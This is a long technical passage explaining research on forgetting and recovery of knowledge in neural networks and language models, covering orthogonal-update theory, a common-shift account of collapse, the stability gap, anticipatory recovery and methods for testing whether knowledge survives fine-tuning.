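*X*<sup>*l*−1</sup> holds the features that enter layer *l*, with one column per input, and *W<sup>l</sup>* is the layer's weight matrix. The identity matrix *I* carries these features forward unchanged, so each layer only adds to them. Transformers have the same kind of shortcut, called a residual connection.

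Training on a new task changes *W* to *W* + Δ*W*. The theory assumes that both matrices are small, with norms of at most δ for *W* and ε for Δ*W* (the norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector). The key assumption is that

$$W^{\top}\Delta W = 0$$

which means that the update writes only in directions at right angles to everything *W* can write. If we ignore the shortcut for a moment, the layer's old output is *Y* = *WX* and the update changes it by Δ*Y* = Δ*W X*. It follows that

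$$Y^{\top}\Delta Y = X^{\top}W^{\top}\Delta W X = 0$$

so the change is at right angles to every old output.

A two-by-two example shows how this works:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.05&0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

The output of *W* can be nonzero only in the first coordinate and that of Δ*W* only in the second, so *W*<sup>T</sup>Δ*W* = 0. For the input (1, 0), *W* produces (0.1, 0) and Δ*W* adds (0, 0.05), which is perpendicular to *W*'s output.

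With the shortcut restored, the layer turns (1, 0) into (1.1, 0) before the update and (1.1, 0.05) after it, so the change is still at right angles to the old output. But for the input (0, 1), the output goes from (0, 1) to (0, 1.05), so the change points in the same direction as the old output. This can happen because the assumption constrains only the output of *W*, not the input that the shortcut adds to it.

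The researchers allow for this by claiming only that the change is nearly at right angles to the leading component, but their proof limits the size of the change and barely constrains its angle. They show that the inner product of the two, which is zero at a right angle, is at most on the order of δ + ε. For an input of length 1, the change made by one layer has a length of at most ε, so its inner product with any direction of length 1 can't exceed ε. The bound would therefore hold even if the change pointed straight along the leading component.

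The theory also limits how far the final features can move when every layer changes:

$$\lVert \tilde{X}^L - X^L \rVert \le L\,\varepsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\lVert X^0 \rVert$$

*X̃<sup>L</sup>* is the final output after the update. With ten layers, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the features could move by up to 24% of the input's length, compared with 1% for a single layer. The researchers give this as another reason for freezing layers, since small changes can add up across the network. The bound holds only approximately because its proof drops a small term. Replacing 1 + δ with 1 + δ + ε makes it hold exactly and raises the 24% to 26%.

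### Do the assumptions hold?

A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix, so it can't reproduce attention or the other non-linear steps of a transformer. The researchers chose a linear stack because the angles in their experiment depended more on a layer's position than on the type of component. This is a reasonable basis for a toy model, but not for assuming that its results apply to a real transformer.

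The condition *W*<sup>T</sup>Δ*W* = 0 is also hard to meet. If *W* is a square matrix of full rank, it can write in every direction, which leaves none for the update, so Δ*W* must be zero. The update in the example was possible only because *W* never wrote to the second coordinate. A randomly initialized matrix almost certainly has full rank, and ordinary training is unlikely to change that. The condition might still hold approximately if *W* writes only weakly in some directions.

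The measured angles don't establish even this approximate version, because they compare one update with another, while the condition compares an update with the weights. The timing also counts against orthogonal updates as the cause of the collapse, since we would expect to see them in the first 150 steps, when accuracy collapsed. Those early steps of Task 1 used nearly the same space as Task 0, which mostly used the same space as pretraining. The separate directions appeared later, after the model had lost the old answers.

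Zheng and colleagues defend the assumption that weights are small by noting that language models often start training that way. But a matrix with small entries can still have a large norm. One initialization rule they cite gives typical entries of about 0.02 in a model with 768 features, and a square random matrix of that size has a norm of about 1.3. The matrices that write into the residual stream start smaller, but 80,000 steps of pretraining could enlarge them considerably.

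Even if all the assumptions held, updates at right angles to the old weights would not guarantee that the model could recover its knowledge. Suppose we replace the update in the example with one that has −1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. The new update still satisfies *W*<sup>T</sup>Δ*W* = 0, but the layer now turns both (1, 0) and (1, 5) into (1.1, 0). If the second coordinate distinguished two people, no later layer could recover the difference.

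The theory rules out this example because the update is too large. If δ + ε is less than 1, every updated layer is invertible, so a single fixed matrix applied to the final features would restore the old features for every input. Retraining on some old examples could find that matrix and recover performance on the others, much as in the recovery test. But this argument works for small updates in any direction, so it doesn't depend on the orthogonality that is central to the theory.

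## How can training on new data alone bring old answers back?

In the recovery test, old answers return because the model retrains on some of the old questions. Palit and colleagues found that old answers can also return while a model trains only on the new facts that caused the loss. They taught a small transformer facts about two sets of invented people, A and B, and then trained it only on new people. Recall of set A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, then slowly declined again, a stage they call erosion.

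The training data stayed the same throughout, so the rebound did not come from switching to a more helpful task, unlike the recovery when medical questions followed counting. Harvey and Stone's networks needed a third set of pairings to recover, but here training on the same new facts first hid the old ones and then brought them back. To find out how, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model that goes through the same three stages.

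### A memory made of keys and values

An associative memory stores pairs of keys and values, and returns the value when given the key. For a fact about a person, the key is the name together with the question, such as where Curtis Chase Emley was born, and the value is the answer. If keys and values are lists of numbers, a single matrix can hold all the pairs:

$$W=\sum_i u_i k_i^\top$$

Here *k<sub>i</sub>* is the key of fact *i* and *u<sub>i</sub>* is its value. Multiplying *W* by a key gives that key's value at full strength, plus a little of every other value whose key is similar. Random keys with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so these extra amounts are small and the right value usually dominates the result.

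*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that such a matrix can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of weights, and that a one-layer transformer can answer factual questions perfectly by using its weights in this way. These results make the associative memory a reasonable simplified model of real language models, though they don't show that real models store facts this way.

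Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found signs that forgetting happens in this kind of memory. They trained a transformer with 44 million weights on invented biographies, then on biographies of new people. Recall of the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network without attention forgot in much the same way. The researchers concluded that the new facts had corrupted the stored ones. Palit and colleagues, including Zucchet, now find that much of a similar loss can be temporary.

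Their model uses keys of the form

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where μ is a direction that all keys share and *e<sub>i</sub>* is a random direction for each fact, both of length 1. The number α sets how much the keys have in common. At α = 0 they are unrelated, and at α = 0.5 the shared part accounts for half of each key's squared length. In a language model, the shared part would correspond to the wording that many facts have in common, such as "The hometown of … is", and the individual part to the name.

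The key then passes through two layers with a normalization step between them:

$$h_i = W_1k_i,\qquad x_i=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert},\qquad p_i=\mathrm{softmax}(W_2x_i)$$

The first layer turns the key into a hidden state *h<sub>i</sub>*, a vector of *d* numbers. Normalization rescales this vector to a fixed length. The second layer gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

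In the simulations, *d* was 128 and there were 32 possible answers, split into two halves of 16. Sets A and B had 128 facts each, with A's answers in the first half and B's in the second. The 128 new facts all had answers in the second half.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The collapse and recovery depend on the shared part of the keys, the concentration of new answers in one half, and the normalization step. Palit and colleagues changed each of these separately and tracked recall of set A.

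| Version of the model | What happens to set A |
|---|---|
| Original | Collapse, partial recovery, erosion |
| Keys with less in common | A slower collapse, and eventually only gradual forgetting |
| New answers from both halves | Gradual forgetting |
| No normalization, or a ReLU in its place | Collapse without recovery |

A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last row shows that normalization is necessary for the recovery but not for the collapse.

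### How a new fact moves the old ones

When the model gets new fact *b* wrong, training changes the first layer to correct it. Let δ<sub>*b*</sub> be the direction in which moving the hidden state of *b* would increase the error fastest. A training step subtracts a small multiple of δ<sub>*b*</sub>*k<sub>b</sub>*<sup>T</sup> from *W*<sub>1</sub>. This also moves the hidden state of every old fact *a*, by an amount proportional to

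$$-(k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b$$

The number in brackets measures how much the two keys overlap. The shared parts contribute α, and the individual parts add a small random amount, positive or negative. With α = 0.5 and 128 dimensions, the overlap is about 0.5, give or take 0.08. Each new fact therefore moves every old state about half as far as it moves its own, and in the same direction.

Averaging over all the new facts makes most of the random amounts cancel, which leaves

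$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

The dot means the rate of change, and δ with a bar is the average error direction of the new facts. The right side does not depend on the old fact *a*, so all the old states move together in what is called the common shift. In the simulations, the formula matched the actual movement to within 16% until the end of the collapse.

The shift is not small because the errors early in training largely point in the same direction. The model's first guesses about the new facts fall in both halves of the answers, while the correct answers are all in the second half. Every correction therefore moves some probability toward that half. The model is also confidently wrong about nearly all the new facts, which increases the shift because of the normalization.

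When the new answers came from both halves, the old states still moved together almost as far, but their push toward the second half was ten times weaker, and the facts in A faded only gradually. A large common movement therefore causes a collapse only if it also favours the wrong answers.

### How an old answer can lose its place

Suppose there are only four possible cities, with Lyon and Oslo in the first half and Boston and Cairo in the second. The model knows that Ana comes from Lyon. Training on new people then adds 5 to the logits of Boston and Cairo, whoever the question is about. The last column shows what might happen much later, after erosion has changed Ana's own entry.

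| City | Before | After the shift | Shift subtracted | After erosion, shift subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Oslo | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Boston | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Cairo | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The shift cuts the probability of Lyon from 93% to 21%, and the model answers "Boston". But Lyon is still 3 ahead of Oslo, as before, so subtracting 5 from the second half restores the right answer. In the last column, Oslo is ahead of Lyon, so subtracting the shift no longer restores the right answer.

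The simulations produced the same pattern. At the lowest point, the model recalled only 17% of the facts in A. Yet for 93% of them, the correct answer still ranked first among the 16 answers in its own half, compared with about 6% by chance. The shift reduced recall of B only slightly because B's answers were in the favoured half.

Palit and colleagues also removed only the part of the first layer's change that acts on μ. At the low point, this raised recall of A from 17% to 100%. Because μ is the same for every key, undoing the change along that one direction could not have supplied 128 separate answers, so the answers must still have been in the weights.

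### Why the shift grows and then retreats

Normalization rescales a hidden state to a fixed length, so a larger shared part leaves a smaller individual part. Suppose the individual part has length 4 and there is no shared part. If training adds a shared part of length 3 at right angles to it, the total length becomes 5. After rescaling, the individual part is four-fifths as long as it would be without the shared part.

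Early in training, this reduces the error on the new facts by weakening their individual parts, which point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers and the shared part interferes with them, so training shrinks the shared part. The shared part of the keys links old and new facts, so the same updates also shrink the shared part of the old states, and the old answers begin to reappear.

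If all the new states have the same shared and individual lengths, the shift follows the equation

$$\dot s=\alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\left(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}}-s\gamma_{\text{ind}}\right)}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here *s* is the length of the common shift and σ is the length of the individual part. The shared margin γ<sub>sh</sub> measures how strongly the shared direction favours the new facts' correct answers over the model's current predictions. The individual margin γ<sub>ind</sub> measures the same thing for the facts' individual parts, and is negative while the model is confidently wrong and becomes positive once it has learned the facts. Everything outside the large brackets is positive, so the shift grows when the bracketed amount is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

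Take α = 0.5, *d* = 100, *s* = 3 and σ = 4. Early in training, the margins might be γ<sub>sh</sub> = 0.5 and γ<sub>ind</sub> = −2:

$$\dot s = 0.5\times10\times\frac{4\,(4\times0.5+3\times2)}{125}=1.28$$

The shift is growing. Later they might be γ<sub>sh</sub> = 0.1 and γ<sub>ind</sub> = 1:

$$\dot s = 0.5\times10\times\frac{4\,(4\times0.1-3\times1)}{125}\approx-0.42$$

The shift is now shrinking, and it would settle at a length of 0.4 if the margins stayed the same. Without normalization, the equation reduces to αγ<sub>sh</sub>, which is 0.05 in the later case. The shift would still be growing slowly, because the equation would have no term to shrink it.

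The reversal comes late because the model learns what the new facts have in common much faster than what distinguishes them. The common part of the model's errors on these facts enters each hidden state with weight α, while a single fact's own error enters with weight 1/N, where N is the number of new facts. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the common part has 64 times the weight.

Palit and colleagues tested a fuller version of the equation that doesn't assume equal lengths, and it matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range. Its inputs were margins measured at every step, so the equation explains how the shift responds to learning but doesn't predict how the learning will go.

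### Why some answers don't return

Errors on the new facts cause training to reverse the shift. This effect fades as the errors disappear, and any remaining shift stays in place. The second layer also becomes biased toward the new answers, and training never reverses this bias. When the researchers froze that layer, recall of A recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

Erosion comes from the small random overlaps between individual keys, the "give or take 0.08" in the earlier example. Because of these overlaps, each new fact moves each old state by a slightly different amount. Nothing reverses these movements, so they accumulate for as long as the model makes errors. They also affect which wrong answers the model gives. When it got a fact in A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a randomly chosen new fact.

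This damage occurs even without the collapse. In one run, the researchers blocked every update along the shared direction. The collapse never happened, and the model still learned the new facts. But after 5,000 steps it recalled only 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% after ordinary training.

### The same stages in small transformers

The main experiment used an eight-layer transformer with attention but without the feed-forward blocks that language models normally have. The model learned six facts, such as birthplace and employer, about each of 2,000 people in set A and 2,000 in set B. The researchers split the possible answers for each attribute in half and gave one half to each set. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers came from B's half.

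At the lowest point, the model recalled 12% of the facts in A, but for 86% of them it still ranked the correct answer first within its own half. Each half contained roughly 60 to 110 answers, so luck can't explain the result.

To test whether the common shift caused the collapse, the researchers calculated the average change in the logits for each attribute across all the people in A, then subtracted it from each person's logits. The collapse disappeared, leaving only slow erosion. Because the correction was the same for everyone, it could move the model back to the right half of the answers but contained no information about where a particular person was born.

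Training alone recovered much less. After 1,200 steps, recall of A in this model was only 29%. In a second transformer, which had feed-forward blocks, recall fell to 53%, rose back to 93% and later fell to about 75%. The amount recovered evidently depends heavily on the network.

The timing supports the explanation. When the researchers varied the learning rate and the number of examples per update, the first transformer reached its low point anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but it had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. This share varies with the number of new people. With 125 instead of 500, the low point came only when the model had learned 89% of the new facts. In the simple model, the shift consistently peaked when the individual margin turned positive, regardless of the number of new facts.

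In the first transformer, the researchers removed 84% of the shift by restoring the weights that determine what attention writes into the hidden state. Restoring the weights that determine which tokens the model attends to removed only 11%. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that attention patterns stay stable while recall collapses.

### Invented people and real products in OLMo 2

Palit and colleagues then turned to OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. It was trained on ordinary text, so its facts aren't sorted into halves. They tested it on 422 facts it had learned in pretraining, such as the citizenship of well-known people and the headquarters of companies. An answer counted as correct if the first token of the right answer was the most probable in the model's whole vocabulary, and the model initially got 87% right.

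They trained it in separate runs on two kinds of new facts, with no old examples. One set described invented people, to whom they had randomly assigned real employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. The other described real but little-known products and their manufacturers. No new answer in either set began with the same token as the answer to a tested old fact.

Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93% within 30 steps, although the model had not learned anything new about them. For every fact that became correct, the model had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but it had ranked a continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. The new documents always stated the answer at that point in the sentence, and the model learned to do the same. This small improvement in task alignment came entirely from training on unrelated facts.

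Recall then fell in both runs. With invented people, it collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then gradually declined. With real products, it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

The researchers attribute the difference to whether the names give clues to the answers. An invented name gives no clue to the person's employer, so once the model has learned which group of answers to choose from, it has to learn each fact separately. A product's name often hints at its manufacturer, since something that sounds like a car probably comes from a carmaker. The pattern the product facts share therefore remains useful, and nothing in training pushes the model to reverse the shift.

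The explanation is plausible, but the two sets also differ in their subjects, their answers and the kinds of questions. A cleaner test would shuffle the manufacturers among the same products. The names would no longer be a clue, so the model should recall the old facts again if the explanation is right.

### Removing one direction from the update

The simple model also predicts that the common shift should occupy a single dominant direction in each change to the weights. We can write any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. The singular value decomposition finds these pieces and orders them by size. If the largest piece of the update is σ<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>, removing it gives

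$$W_{\text{edited}} = W_{\text{trained}}-\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$$

Here σ<sub>1</sub> is the size of the piece, *v*<sub>1</sub> is its input direction and *u*<sub>1</sub> is its output direction. Palit and colleagues made this edit to all 112 weight matrices in OLMo's transformer blocks. The piece they removed accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. As a control, they removed a random piece of the same size. The table shows recall in percent, with the smaller set of 250 invented people.

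| New facts | Step | Old, trained | Old, top direction removed | Old, random direction removed | New, trained | New, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

Removing the top direction restored most of the lost facts in both runs, while removing a random direction changed nothing. Many of the facts that stayed lost after training on products were therefore still in the weights. Recovery was modest without this intervention. With invented people, recall at step 400 was only 10 points higher than at step 80, although it may have been higher in between.

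The edit also removed many of the new facts, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check this, the researchers compared the edited model with the ordinary one at the stage of training when it recalled the same share of the new product facts, 34%. The edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one 73%. The ordinary model did not match the edited model's combination of old and new facts at any stage of training, so the edit did more than undo recent learning.

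The random control is a weaker test than it looks, because in matrices this large a random direction will probably miss nearly everything the model uses. Removing the second- or third-largest piece of each update would be a better test of whether the largest one is special.

### How far does the explanation reach?

These experiments all test recall of single facts, and only one of the models learned from ordinary text. No experiment tests whether a model follows instructions, so they don't establish that a common shift caused the zero scores on TRACE or the misread entailment questions. Palit and colleagues describe their simple model as deliberately extreme and expect this kind of recovery to be weaker on real data.

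If their account of OLMo is right, it may also explain why many instruction-tuned models might not recover by themselves. In a classification task, the text of each question helps predict the label, much as a product's name helps predict its manufacturer. The shift toward the new labels would remain useful, so we would expect it to last until training moved on to something else. This would fit the TRACE results, in which scores returned only after the next task, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

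The account doesn't explain every sudden collapse either. It predicts only gradual forgetting when the old and new people's attributes come from the same pools. Zucchet and colleagues, like Zheng and colleagues, saw recall collapse quickly even though this was apparently the case in their experiments.

### The stability gap

Researchers studying image classifiers had already described a different kind of temporary dip. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every update instead of only at the end of each task. Even with replay, accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply whenever a new task began, then partly recovered. The researchers named this the stability gap.

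Standard testing had missed most of this drop. On a sequence of 20 image tasks, average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but accuracy on the old tasks had at some point fallen to an average low of 0.5%. The drop was also larger when tasks were less alike. In a test with digit images, the average low was 94.3% when each task rotated the images by 10 degrees and 69.2% when it rotated them by 80 degrees.

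De Lange and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in gradients between old and new examples. When a new task starts, the network already handles the old examples well, so they produce almost no gradient and the new task determines nearly every update. Once performance on the old examples has dropped, their gradient grows and the network relearns them. This recovery depends on training with old examples or, in other methods they tested, with a penalty for departing from the old weights or outputs, and Palit and colleagues' models had neither.

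More replay doesn't close the gap. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, trained a network on all the data from every task so far, and accuracy on the first task still dropped each time a new one arrived. They concluded that researchers should pay attention to the path of training as well as its goal. Their own attempt to change the path brought no consistent benefit, but later attempts have reduced the gap. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) uses a different rule for updating the weights, and *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) changes how much each example counts gradually instead of abruptly.

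The parallel is closer in where the damage lies. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) replaced a classifier's final layer with a simple rule that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features. On one set of tasks, accuracy on the old classes fell by as much as 54% of its starting value with the usual final layer, but by at most 14% with the rule. Most of the information about the old classes had therefore survived. However, the researchers recalculated the averages from all the old training images, so the rule could adjust as the features changed. Like subtracting the common shift, this test shows that the old information is still there, but it doesn't show that the network can use it without help.

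In language models, the stability gap can appear without deliberate replay. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, continued pretraining OpenLlama-3B on 50 billion tokens of medical text. Accuracy on medical questions fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its original level. The model steadily improved at predicting medical encyclopedia articles throughout, so it seemed to be gaining medical knowledge even while its accuracy was falling. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

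Guo and colleagues suggest that the model temporarily lost some of its ability to follow instructions. Their evidence is indirect, mainly that scores on common-sense tests dipped in a similar way and that the top layers changed less than the bottom ones early in training. The rebound is also harder to interpret than the one in Palit and colleagues' experiments, because the model could have learned the answers again from billions of tokens of medical text. Palit and colleagues used facts about new invented people, which could not have taught the model anything about the old ones.

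### Anticipatory recovery

Another kind of rebound appears when a model is trained repeatedly on the same documents in the same order. Yang, Jones and colleagues (*Reawakening knowledge*, 2024) trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, on 100 news articles. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who trained Llama-2-7B on Amazon reviews.) The model took ten training steps on each article before moving to the next, and went through the whole sequence five times.

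On the second pass, the loss on the first article rose while the model trained on the others, peaked around article 60, and then began to fall. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass. When the researchers shuffled the other articles on every pass, the loss kept rising until the model trained on the first article again.

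They measure the effect with a recovery score:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{peak loss}-\text{loss just before the article returns}}{\text{peak loss}-\text{loss just after the last training on it}}$$

If the loss is 1.0 just after training on an article, rises to 2.0, then falls to 1.4 before the article returns, the score is 0.6. Larger models generally scored higher, and scores rose sharply between 160 million and 410 million weights. Some image models also showed the effect.

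The researchers' early evidence suggests that the "anticipatory" effect arises because articles close together in the sequence come to affect the weights in similar ways, so training on one helps with its neighbours. This is a simpler explanation than the one the name implies, which is that the model predicts what comes next. Training on an article helps with the one before it almost as much as with the one after it. Over several passes, the last layer's weights trace a loop that returns near its starting point each time, so the final articles in a pass bring the model closer to where it was when it last trained on the first article.

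This recovery therefore depends on the repeated order. The model trains on every article repeatedly, and the effect appears only after it has gone from the last article back to the first. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the old facts never reappear in training, and the new ones don't need to come in any particular order.

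## How can one test whether the knowledge survives?

A recovery in performance after further training is evidence of surviving knowledge only if that training could not have taught the model the answers again. Zheng and colleagues include this condition in their formal definition of spurious forgetting.

### The formal definition

Let *M<sub>A</sub>* be a model that has learned task A. Training on task B turns it into *M<sub>B</sub>*, and further training on a third dataset, A′, turns *M<sub>B</sub>* into *M<sub>A′</sub>*. The three datasets have no knowledge in common. If *L*(*M*) is a model's average loss on test questions from task A, the forgetting is spurious when

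$$L(M_B)\gg L(M_A)\qquad\text{and}\qquad L(M_{A'})=L(M_A)$$

The first condition means that training on B made the model much worse at A, and the second means that training on A′ brought the loss back to its old value. In the biography experiment, B is the set of questions about new people, and A and A′ are the two halves of Task 0.

The argument depends on A and A′ sharing no knowledge. Otherwise, training on the old answers could restore the old loss, and even a model that had forgotten everything would pass the test. The published wording requires only some function that turns *M<sub>B</sub>* into *M<sub>A′</sub>*, and without the restriction on the data, that function could copy the old weights back.

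The datasets may still share a skill, such as how to answer a question about a birthday. Separating the skill from the knowledge is easy with random facts but hard with most real tasks. If we retrained a model on half of the FOMC statements and tested it on the rest, we would be teaching it what hawkish language looks like, which is the knowledge we want to test for. In such cases, the model has to be retrained on a different task, as it was when arithmetic problems revived FOMC accuracy.

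Requiring exact equality is too strict in practice. The biography model recovered to 96%, slightly below its original score, and FOMC accuracy peaked nearly five points below its earlier best. If the losses behaved like these accuracies, neither of the paper's main examples would count as spurious forgetting. A model that ended up slightly better than before wouldn't count either. Some facts may survive while others don't, so it makes more sense to estimate the share that survived.

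Under the definition, one suitable dataset A′ that restores the old loss is enough to show that the model kept its knowledge. A failed attempt doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because another dataset might still work.

An appendix to the same paper counts a fact as knowledge only if the model can use it to answer the question. Taken literally, this would make spurious forgetting impossible, since a model that failed the question would have no knowledge left to recover. The formal definition avoids this problem because it depends on what the model can do after more training.

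### Six tests compared

Retraining is only one way to look for surviving knowledge. The table compares it with five others.

| Test | What success shows | Possible false positives | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient regrading | The reply contains the right answer in another form | A generous grader, or a lucky guess | The model may know the answer without stating it |
| Changed prompts | The model can still give the answer under some wording | Hints, examples that teach the task, or repeated guessing | Another prompt might work |
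| Partial answers | The model can finish an answer that it no longer starts | An opening that gives the answer away | Something may block the rest of the answer too |
| Recovery test | Facts left out of the retraining were still in the weights | Overlapping facts, or answers that are easy to guess | The retraining may have been too short, or harmful in itself |
| Probes of internal states | The network still carries information about the answer | A probe that learns the task by itself | The information may be in another layer, or in a form the probe can't read |
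| Removing a direction from the weights | A small part of the update was blocking the answers | An edit that merely rewinds the training | Several directions may block the answers together |

In Harmon and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct seemed to have forgotten far more than similar models under ordinary pattern matching. When the researchers used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to pick out the final answers instead, the Math model became less of an outlier, although the general trends stayed the same. But the grader saw the reference answer along with each reply, which could have led it to mark vague replies correct. Extracting the answer first and comparing it with the reference afterward would be safer. Grading a model that never learned the material would also show how much undeserved credit the grader gives.

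Prompts can matter even more. When Harmon and colleagues tested models that had gone through extra pretraining on programming or mathematics, the forgetting looked severe with plain chat prompts, but much less so when the prompts included a few solved examples. However, solved examples may teach the task or, in tests of truthfulness and safety, influence the behaviour under study. The researchers suggest trying examples that show the answer format without containing any real knowledge.

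Trying many prompts makes lucky guesses more likely. If a fact counts as surviving when any of ten prompts brings it out, a model that guesses independently among four options will get at least one right 94% of the time. But a failed prompt is weak evidence that the knowledge is lost, since Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuned models often did worse with solved examples in the prompt than without them.

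How much a partial answer gives away depends on the fact. The birthdays of Zheng and colleagues' invented people combine 12 months, 28 days and 200 years. If we start an answer with "May" and the model continues with "28, 1952", it has picked the right one of 5,600 possibilities. But the first word of a company's name often determines the rest, so a model can complete the name without knowing who works there. As with Sun and colleagues' openings and suffixes, we should give the same partial answers to a model that never learned the material, for comparison.

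A probe is itself a small trained model, so it can learn a task instead of detecting whether the network has learned it. For example, a probe trained on a network's internal states for half of a set of film reviews may learn to recognise praise from traces of the words in those states, even if the network never learned to judge sentiment. Training the same probe on a network that was never taught the task would measure this effect. Random facts, such as people's birthplaces, are safer to test because training a probe on some of them doesn't help it predict the rest.

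A successful probe doesn't show that the network can still use the information, and the result may depend on which layer is probed. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that probed BERT, an older language model, layer by layer and found forgetting in the middle and upper layers.

Removing a direction from the weights requires a copy of the model from before the new training, because the edit uses the difference between the old and new weights. Removing that whole difference would restore every old answer, so it would not show that the knowledge had survived. The test is stronger evidence when the edit is small and when it does more than undo the training, a condition that Palit and colleagues checked with OLMo.

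### A recovery test with a control

All the numbers in this example are invented, including those in the variations that follow it.

1. Teach a model facts about many invented people and test it on 400 questions about some of them. It scores 95%.
2. Train it on the new task and repeat the test. It scores 12%.
3. Retrain it briefly on questions about other people from the original set, none of whom appear in the test. It now scores 90% on the test.
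4. Put a control model through the same stages, but never teach it anything about the people in the test. After the same retraining, it scores 15%.

The control's 15% is what a model can score without the facts, by learning the answer format and guessing common answers. We subtract it from both of the other model's scores:

$$\text{surviving share}=\frac{90-15}{95-15}=\frac{75}{80}\approx 94\%$$

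This formula follows from assuming that a model correctly answers every question for which it has the fact, and 15% of the rest. If it has a share *s* of the facts, its score is *s* + 0.15(1 − *s*). A score of 95% then means that it has 94.1% of the facts, and 90% means that it has 88.2%. Dividing 88.2 by 94.1 again gives about 94%.

Without step 3, the model would seem to have lost everything, since its 12% score is below the control's. The 6% loss of facts is only an estimate, because with 400 questions, sampling error alone could plausibly put the surviving share anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

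The control matters most when the answers are easy to learn or guess. With skills such as sentiment classification, the control is likely to score high because the retraining teaches it most of what it needs. If it scored 88%, the surviving share would be only 2/7, or 29%, and even that would mean little because 400 questions are too few to reliably distinguish 90% from 88%.

Giving the same retraining to a copy of the model saved before step 2 would make the result more informative. If this copy drops from 95% to 92%, the retraining itself does some damage, and the surviving share would then be 75/77, or 97%.

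The test can also vary the amount of retraining. If a few dozen examples restore nearly all the answers, the facts were probably easy to reach. If the score levels off near the control's no matter how long the retraining lasts, that is about the best evidence of genuine loss this test can provide, but it isn't proof, because the retraining itself might overwrite facts that had survived.

A control is much harder to find for facts that a model learned from the internet, because any comparable model has probably read them too. This is a good reason to use invented facts. If the researchers saved copies of the model throughout pretraining, as Zheng and colleagues did, an early copy can serve as the control.

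### Sequential knowledge editing

Some of the clearest signs of genuine loss come from knowledge editing, which changes or adds individual facts in a trained model. Zheng and colleagues took 10,000 facts from the ZsRE dataset, which also includes a paraphrase of each question. They split the facts into ten batches of 1,000 and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 20 passes on each batch in turn.

They ran a similar experiment on the much smaller Pythia-410M, with about 16,000 questions and answers from their own Concept-1K benchmark. The table shows how well each model retained its first batch, in percent, as it learned the others.

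| Batches learned | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original wording | 99.82 | 82.18 | 61.58 | 48.65 | 39.46 | 40.28 | 30.79 | 28.15 | 24.07 | 21.23 |
| Llama-3, paraphrase | 96.62 | 74.68 | 52.98 | 43.45 | 35.26 | 36.58 | 28.79 | 26.05 | 22.97 | 20.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 99.84 | 33.73 | 21.54 | 13.71 | 12.98 | 11.11 | 10.71 | 10.53 | 9.27 | 8.39 |

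Llama-3's success on the first batch fell from 99.82% to 21.23%, with only one increase, of 0.8 points after the sixth batch. Pythia's score fell every time. Neither model showed anything like the FOMC rebound. Accuracy also fell more on older batches than on recent ones. At the end, Llama-3 got 21% of the first batch right, 58% of the fifth and 93% of the ninth.

A clash of answer formats is an unlikely explanation, because every batch contains the same kind of question. It is also unlikely that the model had only stopped responding to one particular wording, because it should then have done better on rephrased questions, but it did slightly worse on them at every stage.

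Even so, some of the facts may have survived. Later batches could have biased the model toward their own answers, and this bias might have grown with each new batch. We could check with a recovery test, retraining the final model on 500 facts from the first batch and testing it on the other 500. The control would be a model that learned only batches two to ten before the same retraining.

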